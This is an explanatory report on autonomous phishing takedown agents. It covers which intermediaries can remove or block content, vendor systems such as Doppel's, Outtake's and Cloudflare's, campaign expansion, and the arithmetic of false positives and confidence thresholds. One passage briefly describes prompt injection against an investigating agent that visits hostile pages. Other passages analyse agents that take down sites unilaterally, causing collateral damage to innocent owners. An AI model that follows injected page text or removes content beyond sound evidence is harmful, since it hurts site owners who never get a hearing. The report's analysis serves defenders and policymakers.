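# Errors and Abuse in Autonomous Takedown Agents

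## What a takedown is and who can carry one out

A takedown makes something on the internet unavailable because someone has judged it harmful or unlawful. The target can be a page, a user's account, a website or the server behind it. Film studios use takedowns against pirated copies, banks against imitations of their login pages, and social platforms against accounts that break their rules. The reporter is the person, company or program that asks for the removal, and the intermediary is the business that can remove or block what others publish.

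Phishing is a common reason for such requests. A phishing page imitates a bank, a shop or a postal service so that visitors type in their passwords or card numbers. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted nearly two million phishing attacks between May 2024 and April 2025, an increase of over 180% since 2021. APWG, an industry group that pools phishing reports, found in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) that phishing by text message rose another 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026. In the second half of 2025, the network company Cloudflare received roughly 404,000 abuse reports about content it hosts, of which 258,592 concerned phishing, according to its *Transparency Report* for that period.

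Volumes like these are one reason defenders use software. A takedown agent is a program that investigates a suspected threat over several steps and then requests or carries out the removal itself, often without a person reviewing the case. The harm a mistaken agent can do depends heavily on which intermediary acts on its judgment.

### One phishing page, eight places to act

Suppose a company called Stallhouse runs stallhouse.example, which hosts online shops for four thousand small traders. One shop, a pottery, is at stallhouse.example/pottery. An intruder guesses the potter's password and adds a page, stallhouse.example/pottery/parcel, which copies a postal service's payment form and collects card numbers.

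The potter, who owns the site, can delete that page and change the password, and no other trader will notice. Stallhouse, the platform, can also delete the page, or it can suspend the whole shop. Suspending the shop is quicker if nobody knows what else the intruder changed, but the potter loses a day's trade or more.

Stallhouse rents its servers from a hosting company. Some hosts can delete a single file from a customer's server. Others can only switch off the server, which takes every shop on it offline.

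A content delivery network (CDN) is a set of servers between a site's host and its visitors that passes traffic along, keeps temporary copies and filters out attacks. Cloudflare, which runs such a network, cannot delete what another company hosts, so it generally forwards removal requests to the host. It puts a warning page in front of phishing sites. In the second half of 2025, it took 427,125 actions against phishing and other technical abuse on services where it was neither host nor registrar.

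A registrar is the company that sells a domain name, here stallhouse.example. It controls the name's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into the numeric addresses of servers, but has no access to any page. Its tool is the domain hold. *EPP Status Codes*, a guide from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, describes two versions. A registrar sets "clientHold" to instruct the registry, the organisation that runs a whole ending such as .io, not to activate the domain in the DNS. The registry can set "serverHold" itself, and its codes take precedence over the registrar's.

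Either hold makes all four thousand shops unreachable. Email stops working too, because it also depends on the domain name, as the domain wholesaler OpenSRS explains. If Stallhouse's contact address is on the same domain, a message explaining the hold may never arrive. A hold like this took the game marketplace itch.io's whole domain offline in December 2024. The phishing page stays on the server, and DNIB points out that anyone who knows the numeric address may still reach it. Unless somebody deletes the page, visitors can reach it through the domain again when the hold ends.

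Domain holds make much more sense when the criminal bought the name. If the intruder had registered parcel-fee.example for the purpose, a hold would not take any honest shops offline. DNS Abuse Institute's *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations* distinguishes malicious domains from benign ones that somebody has broken into, and reports that the second group makes up a substantial percentage of domains involved in phishing and malware. For a registry that has identified a malicious registration, *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021) calls suspension the most common and typically the most effective remedy, but also lists giving the registrar a limited time to investigate first as an option. Under the contract terms in ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, registrars are to consider "the possibility of associated collateral damage"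 when they choose a response. ICANN advises, in a passage reproduced in TLD Risk's *Domain Abuse*, that suspending a compromised domain may not be appropriate.

The last two layers leave the page where it is and stop people from reaching it. A blocklist is a shared list of addresses judged dangerous, which browsers, networks and security products use to refuse connections. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a blocklist operator collects suspicious addresses, checks them and adds those it confirms. An entry for stallhouse.example/pottery/parcel would warn people away from the phishing page alone, while one for stallhouse.example would warn them away from every shop. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share of browsers that use Google's or Microsoft's list at 93.3%, so browser warnings reach nearly everyone.

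Finally, an internet provider can refuse to look up a blocklisted domain name for its subscribers. Encryption normally hides the rest of the web address from the provider, so it cannot block only the potter's page. Which names it blocks depends heavily on the list it picks. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free blocklists with a week of real DNS lookups on one network in June 2025, and two of the lists had no matches in common.

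| Who acts | Smallest thing it can remove or block | Who else loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner (the potter) | The phishing page | Nobody |
| Platform (Stallhouse) | The phishing page | Nobody; the potter, if the platform suspends the shop |
| Host | One file, or the whole server if it cannot reach the files | Every shop on the server, in the second case |
| Content delivery network | Access to one address or site, usually with a warning page | Every shop, if the warning covers the site |
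| Registrar | The whole domain | All four thousand shops, and everyone with a mailbox on the domain |
| Registry | The whole domain | The same people, and the registrar cannot override the hold |
| Browser warning list | Access to one page | Every shop, if the entry covers the domain |
| Internet provider | Access to one domain name | Every shop, but only for that provider's subscribers |

In every row the judgment about the page is correct. The other traders' losses are collateral damage, meaning harm to people who were not the target. A false positive is a different kind of error, in which a system judges a legitimate item harmful. For example, the potter might put up a genuine form for paying delivery charges, and an agent might mistake it for phishing. A false positive can also cause collateral damage, depending on which layer acts on it. If Stallhouse acts on this one, the potter loses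 one page, but if the registrar does, four thousand traders lose their shops.

### Who reports, who decides, who executes

Every takedown involves three roles. The reporter asks for a removal, the decider judges whether the request is justified, and the executor makes the change. In the Stallhouse case, the postal service's security contractor might report the page, the registrar's abuse desk might decide to impose a hold, and the registry would execute it by leaving the name out of the DNS.

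Reporters influence the outcome of a takedown because they choose who receives the request. The law firm Troutman advises brand owners that a request to the registrar can be a fast, inexpensive option against repeat impersonators if it includes clear evidence of the brand's rights and of bad faith. Registrars often respond by suspending the domain. A reporter who wants one page removed loses nothing when the whole domain is suspended, so they have little reason to avoid sending the request to the wrong layer.

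Still, a reporter cannot force a takedown when somebody else makes the decision. Kaur and colleagues ran an investigating agent on newly certified websites for 28 days in October 2026. It flagged 4,054 sites. The researchers checked the flags by hand, confirmed 4,042 as scams and reported those to hosting providers and four blocklist operators. At the start, 17.7% of the sites were already offline. A week later 41.3% were offline, which left nearly three in five still up. The researchers acknowledge that some of the increase may be unrelated to their reports, since criminals also abandon their own sites.

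One company can also hold all three roles. A platform that scans its own pages, judges them and deletes them needs nobody's agreement.

### What makes an agent's power unilateral

An agent chooses each step based on what it has just found, whereas an ordinary classifier looks at an item once and returns a score. Kaur and colleagues built an agent that opens pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms with fictitious details and searches the web for the company that a site supposedly represents. On one fake prize page, it completed the survey, played the gift-box game and entered a dummy shipping address before reaching a request for a credit card. In tests, its investigations took a median of 43.8 seconds and nine tool calls.

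All that investigating gives the agent no power over anybody's website. Its power becomes unilateral when it acts before the affected person is heard and without another party's consent. If Stallhouse's own agent suspends the potter's shop and the potter finds out the next morning, both conditions hold. An agent that emails the potter and waits a day for an answer before suspending the shop does not meet the first condition. An agent that sends a report to a registrar, where an employee reads the evidence and may refuse, does not meet the second, even though the potter gets no more warning than in the first case.

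The case is harder when a machine receives the report. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) mentions registrars, including Freenom, that have programming interfaces for taking down phishing domains immediately, and Cloudflare already resolves most phishing reports about hosted content automatically. Two companies take part in such a removal, so on paper one has consented to the other's request. That consent is meaningful only if the receiving software checks the evidence itself. If it acts on the report without checking, the reporter's agent has in effect decided the case, and its power is unilateral whatever the contract says.

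Unilateral action is not wrong in itself. Defenders argue that phishing takedowns would be of little use if they had to wait for the accused party's response.

### Why defenders want speed

Most phishing pages do not last long. Lee and colleagues took 286,237 phishing addresses from APWG's shared feed and checked them every 30 minutes in a five-month study. The median page lasted 5.46 hours, and the mean was 54 hours because a minority survived for weeks. Pages imitating the US Postal Service, much like the one on the potter's site, lasted a median of 1.76 hours. A reviewer who gets to a report on the next working day will usually find the page gone.

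These lifetimes start when an address enters the feed, so they exclude any time the page was online before anyone reported it. Other studies measure different intervals. *INFERMAL* (2025) measures from blocklisting to action in the DNS, and notes that defenders typically deal with phishing within the first day. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* measures from the purchase of the domain to its blocklisting, and finds a median of 16.3 days for malicious domains and 86 days for compromised ones. The last figure presumably includes a long period of legitimate use before the domain was compromised. It is also unclear how much of the short lifespan is due to defenders. Lee and colleagues found that 67% of the phishing domains imitating the ten most-copied brands ended in a DNS failure, but that can happen either because a registrar suspended the domain or because the phisher dropped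 it.

Browser warnings often come too late to replace removal. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, detected 18.4% of the addresses that Lee and colleagues followed, and about 84% of those detections came after the page was down. Kaur and colleagues found that four protection tools together initially recognised only 27.5% of their confirmed scam sites.

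The timing of victims' visits matters most, but the detailed evidence on it is older. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traced visits to phishing pages that imitated one large financial company between October 2018 and September 2019. On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. The pages were detected about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to peak. Individual victims can act much faster. The median time for users to fall for a phishing email is 49 seconds, according to a figure from the telecoms company Verizon relayed in DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024).

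Oest and colleagues also found that 37.73% of victim visits took place after detection. In their data, removing every page the moment it was detected would therefore have prevented fewer than four visits in ten. Preventing the rest would have required earlier detection, which agents may also help with. *PhishLumos* (2025), a system of several cooperating agents, identified phishing campaigns a median of 192.8 hours (about eight days) before human analysts at Japan's national incident response centre verified them. It also found 77,391 addresses missing from the researchers' original data, 80.5% of which were later flagged by at least one security engine. The remaining fifth could be phishing that every engine missed or legitimate pages that the system misidentified, and an operator who removed them all on the first day would not have known which.

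The case for acting quickly is also stronger for some attacks than for others. Oest and colleagues found that the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the victims, and that some campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months on a single compromised domain. Spending a few hours contacting the site's owner would have added little to the months such a campaign had already been online, and a hasty hold does the most collateral damage when the domain is a compromised one.

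## How takedown agents detect, decide and act

Doppel and Outtake sell takedown agents to companies that criminals imitate. Both have used OpenAI's language models, and OpenAI has published a customer story about each. *Doppel’s AI defense system stops attacks before they spread* (OpenAI, 2025) covers Doppel's system as of October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) described Outtake's in July 2025. The stories explain which model makes which decision and which steps involve a person. They were written to sell a product, so the savings they report are vendors' claims. Either company may also have changed models since.

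### Collecting signals and fetching the page

An agent first collects possible targets for takedown. Doppel takes in millions of domains, web addresses and accounts every day. Fixed rules and o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, discard obvious noise and extract features for the later stages. Outtake's agents crawl websites, app stores, social platforms and ads. Customers supply whitelists of what is genuine in advance, along with brand guidelines and intellectual property policies.

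A whitelist only protects what the customer remembers to put on it. If it isn't listed, a licensed reseller or a regional office that built its own website can look a lot like an impersonator.

Next the agent has to see the page, which phishers try to prevent. Many use cloaking, showing harmless content to security scanners and the phishing page to victims. In the main test set of *PhishLumos*, cloaking or access errors hid the content of 77.0% of the 6,020 phishing addresses from automated scanners. That share rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024.

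Some newer agents get around this by acting more like visitors. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) gives a language model tools that turn a page's code into readable text, assess a screenshot, extract suspicious links and search the web for the site's reputation. The agent in *TraceScope* (2026) clicks and types on a page, marks each action on its screenshots and keeps a written log.

Outtake's Recon Agent, launched in April 2026, runs on Anthropic's Claude AI models. It can write and run its own code, and it can try a login on a phishing page to find out where the stolen passwords go, according to Anthropic's *How Outtake built a cyber investigator on Claude*. Visiting hostile pages exposes it to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a page's text. Outtake assumes that somebody may hijack the agent, so it runs the agent in an isolated environment. The isolation protects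 Outtake's own systems, but a hijacked agent could presumably still return a wrong finding about somebody's website.

### Classifying what it finds

Doppel's system classifies each item in three steps. First, GPT-5 runs several prompts in parallel, each written for one kind of threat, to look for signs such as impersonation or brand misuse. A version of o4-mini trained on the decisions of Doppel's analysts then combines the answers and labels the item malicious, benign or ambiguous. Finally, GPT-5 checks the label and writes a justification. If confidence is above a threshold, the system starts the takedown automatically. Analysts get the cases where confidence is low or the results conflict, and Doppel uses their decisions to retrain the model.

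The training method, reinforcement fine-tuning, scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Doppel scored answers against its analysts' verdicts and also rewarded clear reasoning. It mainly wanted consistency, because analysts sometimes judged the same threat differently.

A consistent model can still repeat the same mistake. If the analysts tended to mistake fan sites for impersonators, the model would learn to do the same. Retraining might not fix this, because the analysts' corrections come from cases where the model is uncertain, which exclude its confident false positives. To find those, Doppel would need to audit a sample of the model's confident decisions or hear from the people affected, but OpenAI doesn't mention Doppel doing either.

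Outtake's system divided the work differently in July 2025. GPT-4.1 read screenshots, transcripts and images, named the type of abuse and decided whether the system should act. Another model, o3, looked for connections between cases. Customers wrote the rules, and their security and legal teams could step in on edge cases or override a decision, which let them stop a mistaken takedown. The owner of the targeted site had no access to these controls and might not know that the case existed.

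In *Long Running Agents*, an Anthropic webinar, Outtake's chief executive Alex Dhillon said that the Recon Agent combines several warning signs before it treats something as harmful. Dhillon's example was a website connected to a Telegram group, which most websites are not. That is some evidence of harm, but honest small businesses also answer customers on Telegram, so the judgment depends heavily on the other signs.

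In early runs, the agent sometimes failed to save evidence or leapt to a "crazy conclusion" about who was behind a campaign, according to Jack Hayford, who leads work on Outtake's agent platform. Adding instructions to the prompt did not reliably help, because the agent tended to ignore them as its runs grew longer. Outtake moved the required steps into the surrounding software, and it now uses other agents to grade the transcripts, which can cover half an hour of work.

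Neither Doppel nor Outtake appears to publish a false positive rate, the share of legitimate items that its system wrongly flags. Doppel's *AI Agents in Cybersecurity* claims that an earlier version of its system, built on OpenAI's o1 model, had a lower false positive rate than the company's human analysts, but gives neither number. Doppel now advertises a "takedown success rate", which presumably measures how often a requested removal goes through, so the mistaken removal of a legitimate site would count as a success.

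### From one page to a whole campaign

Removing one phishing page does little harm to a criminal who has fifty more. Many agents therefore start from one bad page, look for everything that seems related to it and try to remove all of it, a practice called campaign expansion.

Hayford demonstrated this in the webinar with an anonymised case involving a fake bank website. The Recon Agent connected the site to a Google search ad that sent victims there, a Telegram account posing as customer support and a Facebook profile impersonating one of the bank's executives. It kept investigating until it had found a large network of accounts and sites, some dating back a year. Hayford said Outtake could then "take down the whole lot". The agent's investigations take a median of about 16 minutes.

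An ad that leads straight to a fake login page is clearly part of the fraud, but other links are much weaker evidence. Doppel's *Stop Brand Impersonation in Less Than 1 Hour, Not 58 Days* (2026) gives an example in which a fake Instagram profile links to an imitation website, which shares an IP address (the numeric address of a server) with five dormant domains. Doppel's agent requests the removal of all seven at once. Nobody has published anything harmful on the dormant domains, so the case against them depends entirely on the shared IP address. That may be good evidence if a criminal rents the whole server, but on shared hosting, one IP address can serve thousands of unrelated sites.

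In its announcement of the Recon Agent, Outtake promises to intercept attacks while criminals are still doing research and setting up infrastructure, before they contact any targets. Acting this early could prevent all of the harm from an attack, but it also means judging sites before they have any phishing content to check.

The most detailed public example of expansion is the academic system in *PhishLumos*. It starts with one suspicious web address, and a supervising agent sends specialised agents to look up the address's past scans, its domain's history, the other domains on its IP address and its certificates (the files that identify a site to browsers). After each result, the supervisor chooses which lead to follow. If a newly registered domain redirects to google.com, for instance, the supervisor flags possible cloaking and has the hosting checked next. The system treats cloaking as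 a positive result only if it also finds matching clues, such as a reused certificate or a shared range of IP addresses.

Another agent then writes seven to ten search rules that might describe the campaign. It tries each rule on a small sample from a database of scanned pages, asks the model how many matches seem to belong to the campaign, and keeps the best rules. One rule matched any page on a certain IP address that returned a "403 Forbidden" error during a four-month period in 2024, and found 65 new web addresses. Another matched domains that fitted a pattern anywhere in an autonomous system, a large block of the internet under one operator, and found 4,118. Such a broad rule keeps working when phishers move from one IP address to another, but it could also match an honest customer of the same operator.

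The tests leave it unclear how often that happens. The researchers used 103 campaigns that Japan's national incident response centre had verified, plus 1,000 legitimate addresses, including corporate and top-ranking websites. They report a false positive rate of 0.1%, but they counted an address as flagged when an investigation that started from it produced a valid rule. The 0.1% therefore measures how often the system wrongly opens a case against a legitimate site, not how many legitimate sites a rule matches once a case is open. To test the latter, the researchers checked against top-ranking websites and found no false positives, which is reassuring for large companies. A small shop on cheap shared hosting is a more likely victim, and neither test looked specifically for such sites.

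A longer version of the study, which Help Net Security covered in June 2026, ran for six months and started from 600 difficult addresses. The system could write rules for just over half of them, and those rules led to 192,407 more addresses, or roughly 600 for each starting address that produced a rule. At least one security engine later flagged 92.0% of the new addresses. A flag from one engine is a low bar, and about 15,400 addresses still did not meet it. *PhishLumos* describes the system as "an analyst-facing offline tool" and lists takedown requests among the uses for its output. This design gives an analyst a chance to look at the addresses before anyone requests their removal.

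Registrars may soon have to look for related domains too. In August 2026, ICANN (2026) published a working group's preliminary recommendations, under which a registrar that finds one abusive domain would have to investigate the customer's other domains, but would not have to suspend them. A shared account is usually better evidence than a shared IP address, because one customer controls everything in it. It can still mislead when a web designer registers domains for dozens of clients under one account.

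### Choosing a channel, writing the notice and following up

The agent then has to decide where to send its requests. Doppel's *Autonomous disruption for modern social engineering* (2026) lists registrars, hosts, CDNs, ad networks, messaging providers, app stores and social platforms. Doppel calls its approach "infrastructure-first", meaning it targets the services behind a campaign as well as the visible page. It does not explain how its agent distinguishes between a domain that a criminal bought and one like stallhouse.example, where a hold would also take honest shops offline.

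Dhillon named Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Google as examples of the hosts, registrars and search engines involved in removing a site. Dhillon described getting their cooperation as "a very, very long uphill battle" and credited Outtake's success to the quality of its evidence. Such relationships help when the evidence is good, but they could also lead an intermediary to check a familiar reporter's requests less closely.

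Outtake writes and sends notices using function calling, in which a language model fills in a structured command and ordinary software executes it. Once a case meets the customer's criteria, the agent compiles the evidence, drafts a notice to suit the platform's requirements and files it. Outtake logs these actions. Doppel's agent submits requests through registrars' and platforms' programming interfaces, with an AI-written rationale intended to speed up review. Doppel's customers also receive a justification for each automated takedown, but OpenAI does not mention sending one to the site's owner.

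Doppel's agent handles follow-up messages until the target goes offline. An intermediary that wants more evidence or is inclined to refuse may therefore be corresponding with software.

Doppel claims that its system cut analysts' workload by 80%, tripled the number of threats it can handle and reduced response times from hours to minutes. Removal takes longer, with a claimed median of under ten hours. Outtake claims to have cut takedowns from 60 days to hours. Doppel puts the industry average at 58 days, but Lee and colleagues found that the median phishing page lasted 5.46 hours. The vendors may be counting fake profiles and unusually persistent sites, but neither explains its baseline.

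It is also unclear how often a person reviews a case before the notice goes out. In May 2026 Doppel wrote that its takedowns often finish "entirely without human intervention", but its July datasheet mentions in-house operators who manage enforcement around the clock. OpenAI says Outtake's agent files notices automatically, but also refers to analysts who do "final reviews". Perhaps people review only some kinds of cases, but neither Doppel nor Outtake publishes the proportions.

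### What happens when Cloudflare receives a report

Cloudflare used to have an investigator read each phishing report, look at the website and decide what to do. This became unsustainable as the number of reports grew, and during 2024 the company introduced the system that Cloudflare (2025) describes.

A scanner loads the reported address and records the page's code, network requests and other attributes. Cloudflare's machine-learning classifiers assess the code. The system also compares technical traces from the scan with threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of known malicious sites and infrastructure. It then applies a set of rules to these results to decide whether the address is phishing and what to do about it. Cloudflare based the rules on how its investigators had responded to similar reports. Inconclusive cases go to an investigator.

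Cloudflare examines the page itself, which provides a real check on the reporter. The company acknowledges that reporters make mistakes and that some deliberately try to "weaponize abuse processes", and says its rules have to allow for both. Like Doppel's trained model, however, rules based on past decisions will tend to repeat any mistakes investigators made.

Cloudflare resolved 37% of phishing reports automatically in the first half of 2024 and 78% in the second. Over the same period, the median time to act on reports about hosted pages fell from 3.4 days to under an hour. The automated share then dipped before reaching a new high at the end of 2025.

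| Phishing on Cloudflare's hosting services | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 131,405 | 258,592 |
| Share of reports resolved automatically | 62% | 89% |
| Reports that led to action | 40,596 | 177,864 |
| Actions on Cloudflare's own initiative | 82,498 | 237,822 |
| Counter-notices and appeals | 166 | 840 |

Software can resolve a report without removing anything. In the second half of 2025, it resolved 229,797 reports, but only 177,864 reports led to any action by Cloudflare or its customer. Software must therefore have closed at least 51,933 reports, about 23% of those it resolved, without a removal, for instance because they were invalid or Cloudflare had already dealt with the page.

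Cloudflare's median time to resolve phishing reports automatically was again under an hour, and few customers can read a notice, check their site and object that quickly, especially at night. For reports about hosted content that Cloudflare did not handle automatically, across all types of abuse, the median was 154 hours. That time includes a period for notifying the customer.

The 840 counter-notices and appeals equal about 0.2% of the 415,686 phishing actions in that period. This share does not measure the error rate because criminals rarely have a reason to appeal, some honest owners never learn how, and Cloudflare does not publish how many of the 840 succeeded. Cloudflare does not appear to have published figures for the first half of 2026; in July 2026, its transparency page still presented the second half of 2025 as the latest period.

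Cloudflare also practises campaign expansion. In the second half of 2025 it "investigated indicators" for certain accounts and automatically ended R2 file-storage service for 59,843 related accounts. It reports this number right after its copyright figures, so the terminations probably concern pirated streams more than phishing. *Innovating to address streaming abuse*, which Paine wrote for Cloudflare, supports that reading. It describes how reports from several large rights holders led the company to end hosting services for another 21,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Cloudflare has not published which indicators make an account "related". It received no copyright counter-notices in the second half of the year, but a customer who loses service because of a link to another account may have no copyright notice to answer.

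### Agents inside an organisation's own network

Some security agents act only within the organisation that uses them. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature, for example, looks for signs of an active intruder on a company's network. Microsoft says the feature contains the affected device and the user accounts on it as soon as it detects an attack. Containment blocks the device's incoming and outgoing communication. The feature can also suspend an account that an attacker has taken over.

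A mistake here can lock an employee out during the working day or cut off a server that other staff need. But the organisation chose the software and bears most of the loss, and its own security team can reverse the action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the same screen that lists what the software did. By contrast, a website owner whose site is reported by somebody else's agent has to persuade an outside company to restore it.

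### From drafting a report to executing a removal

These systems differ in how much they leave to people. The table orders them from the least autonomous to the most.

| What the software does | What a person still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates and drafts a report | Whether to send it | PhishLumos, if an analyst reviews its output |
| Sends the report | Whether to remove the target | An Outtake notice that a registrar's employee reads |
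| Sends the report to other software, which decides | Only the cases that either system finds unclear | An automated notice to Cloudflare about a page it hosts |
| Removes the target itself | Whether to reverse the removal | Microsoft's automatic attack disruption |
| Removes the target and whatever seems related | Whether to reverse each removal | Cloudflare's action against 59,843 related accounts |

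An agent's place in the table can depend on who receives its report. If Outtake's agent sends the same notice to a registrar with a human abuse desk and to a host with an automated one, a person decides only the first request, and Outtake may not know which recipient is automated.

The potter's genuine form for delivery charges shows how a mistake could pass through two automated systems. Suppose that the form carries the postal service's logo, that the postal service uses an agent like Doppel's, and that Stallhouse's host handles reports as Cloudflare does. The potter is not on the postal service's whitelist. The agent finds a postal logo above a request for card details on a domain the postal service does not own, labels the page malicious with high confidence and sends a report. The host's scanner loads the page and finds the same logo and request. These match the scanner's rules, so the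 host removes the page within the hour.

Both companies employ people to review uncertain cases, but neither system rated this one uncertain, so the potter may be the first person to look at it. The host's check also added less protection than a second opinion normally would, because it relied on much the same evidence as the agent's. If the agent's operator had already sent the address to a threat feed that the host consults, the host might have taken the operator's report as independent confirmation.

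Both sides of a takedown can be automated. Vendors file notices automatically, Cloudflare offers an API for submitting abuse reports, and its software resolves 89% of the phishing reports about pages it hosts. There is no public count of how often both sides are automated in the same case. Multiplying Cloudflare's 89% by Doppel's 80% would not give that share, because Doppel's figure measures the reduction in analysts' work, not the share of cases automated.

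## How often removal systems are wrong, and how sure they need to be

The share of an agent's takedowns that are mistaken depends on how common phishing is among the pages it examines, as well as on its false positive rate. The same software can be wrong in 10% of its takedowns in one job and 99% in another.

### The rates and how they fit together

Four rates describe how well an agent does when it checks a set of pages for phishing.

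| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Base rate | phishing pages ÷ all pages examined |
| Recall | phishing pages flagged ÷ all phishing pages |
| False positive rate | legitimate pages flagged ÷ all legitimate pages |
| Precision | phishing pages flagged ÷ all pages flagged |

False positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both get worse when an agent flags more legitimate pages. The false positive rate is the chance that the agent will flag an honest site, which matters to the site's owner, while a registrar reading the agent's report needs to know its precision, the chance that the report is right.

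One formula connects all four:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that a flagged page is phishing equals the share of all pages that are phishing and get flagged, divided by the share of all pages that get flagged, whether phishing or legitimate. When almost all pages are legitimate, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

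### One classifier, two jobs

Suppose an agent scans a million web pages, of which 1,000 are phishing pages. It catches 984 of them, or 98.4%. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also flags 99,900 of the 999,000 legitimate pages. Only 984 of its 100,884 flags are correct, so its precision is about 1%.

If the same agent instead reviews 2,000 pages that users have reported, half of them phishing, it again catches 984 of the 1,000 phishing pages. But there are now only 1,000 legitimate pages, and it wrongly flags 100 of them, so its precision is 91%.

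| False positive rate | Legitimate pages flagged in the scan | Precision in the scan | Legitimate pages flagged in the queue | Precision in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 1% | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | fewer than 1 | 99.99% |

To be as reliable in the scan as it is in the queue, the agent needs a false positive rate a thousand times lower.

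A reasonable guess is that half the reports in a queue are real. Cloudflare says it acted on 31% of reports of phishing on its hosting services in the first half of 2025 and 69% in the second. Those shares are only a rough guide to the base rate, because some of the reports it didn't act on were about pages it had already dealt with. If they were the true base rates, an agent with a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 82% in the first half and 96% in the second. The real precision might be lower. People usually report a page because it looks suspicious, so the legitimate pages in a queue are probably harder to tell from phishing than legitimate pages in general.

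During campaign expansion, an agent moves from reviewing reported pages to something closer to scanning. A reported page may have an even chance of being phishing, but the thousands of addresses that match a broad search rule may include many legitimate sites, so a classifier that did well on the reports can do badly on the matches.

A second check helps if it is independent of the first. The agent in the example flags 98.4% of phishing pages and 10% of legitimate ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of phishing by 9.84. In the scan, the odds start at 1 to 999. One flag raises them to about 1 to 102, and a flag from a second, independent checker with the same rates raises them to about 1 to 10. After a third such flag, the page is roughly as likely to be phishing as legitimate. A check that looks at the same evidence, like the host's scan of the potter's delivery form, adds much less.

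### What detectors achieve in tests

The 98.4% and the 10% come from a real system, *PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025), in which four language-model agents examine a page's address, code, text and use of brand names. A moderator checks whether the four agree and can order another round of debate, and a judge then gives the verdict. The researchers tested it on samples from two datasets, with 500 phishing and 500 legitimate pages in each sample. On average, it caught 492 phishing pages and wrongly flagged 50 legitimate ones per sample. Its precision was 91%, but it was that high only because half the pages were phishing.

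The false positive rate varied widely by model. On one of the datasets, it was 5.2% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14.4% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debate also greatly reduced false positives. When Li and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o mini whether each page was phishing, 61% of its flags were right, which works out to about 317 wrongly flagged pages out of 500. With the debate, the same model wrongly flagged 51, but each verdict took 37.5 seconds instead of 4.7.

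These models are several generations old, and newer agents can do far better. When Kaur and colleagues manually checked the flags their agent raised on live websites, 99.7% were correct.

But a low false positive rate in a test may not carry over to other legitimate pages. One of the two PhishDebate datasets drew its legitimate pages from the 50,000 most popular domains, which are unlikely to include a pottery shop. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a related task, detecting phishing emails. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails. The best instructions caught up to 93.7% of the phishing with a false positive rate of 3.8%. They relied heavily on whether an email's links led to the sender's own domain, which was true of nearly all the legitimate emails in the test. But real companies often link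 to another company's document service or meeting tool, and the false positive rate rose sharply on legitimate emails with such links.

Litvak also found that adding the same permission to the instructions raised the false positive rate by 2.6 percentage points on one model and by 65 on another. An operator who changes the model or rewords the prompt therefore can't assume the old error rate still holds.

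### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Whether 91% precision is good enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a page is phishing, C_wrong the cost of removing a legitimate page, and C_miss the cost of leaving a phishing page online. Removing the page has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because the removal is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Leaving it online has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Removal is the better choice when

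p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

If missing a phishing page and wrongly removing a legitimate one do equal harm, the agent should remove a page only when it is more likely than not to be phishing. If a missed phishing page does four times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 20%. Four out of five pages removed right at that threshold would be legitimate, but removing the fifth would prevent enough harm to make up for those mistakes.

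C_miss should include only the harm that a removal would prevent. In Oest and colleagues' data, most visits took place before anyone detected the page, and a takedown cannot undo those. C_miss is also lower for a page that would have disappeared within hours anyway. C_wrong grows with every day it takes the owner to get the page restored.

The calculation changes when the action also hits other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly removing the potter's page costs €500 and missing a phishing page costs €2,000. If Stallhouse's host can only switch off the whole server, every other shop on it loses €100. Those shops lose the money whether or not the page is phishing. If K is their total loss, removal costs (1 − p) × C_wrong + K, and the threshold becomes

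p > (C_wrong + K) ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

| Other shops taken offline | Their total loss | Probability of phishing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | 20% |
| 5 | €500 | 40% |
| 10 | €1,000 | 60% |
| 15 | €1,500 | 80% |
| 20 | €2,000 | 100% |
| 3,999 | €399,900 | No probability is high enough |

With more than 20 other shops on the server, switching it off does more harm than good even if the agent is certain. A better classifier would not help, because the losses come from the choice of action. A hold on stallhouse.example would cost the other traders nearly €400,000 to prevent €2,000 of fraud. The result would be different if thieves were about to use the phishing page to empty thousands of bank accounts. In practice, nobody knows these costs precisely.

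The formula also gives equal weight to a euro lost by a fraud victim and a euro lost by a trader. Someone who believes that innocent traders have a right not to lose their shops for other people's benefit would want a higher threshold than the formula gives.

An operator that counts only its own losses will want a much lower confidence threshold for removal. A brand-protection vendor hears from its customer when a phishing page stays up, but it may never hear from the owner of a site it took down by mistake. In that case C_wrong, the vendor's own loss from a wrongful takedown, is close to zero, and so is its threshold.

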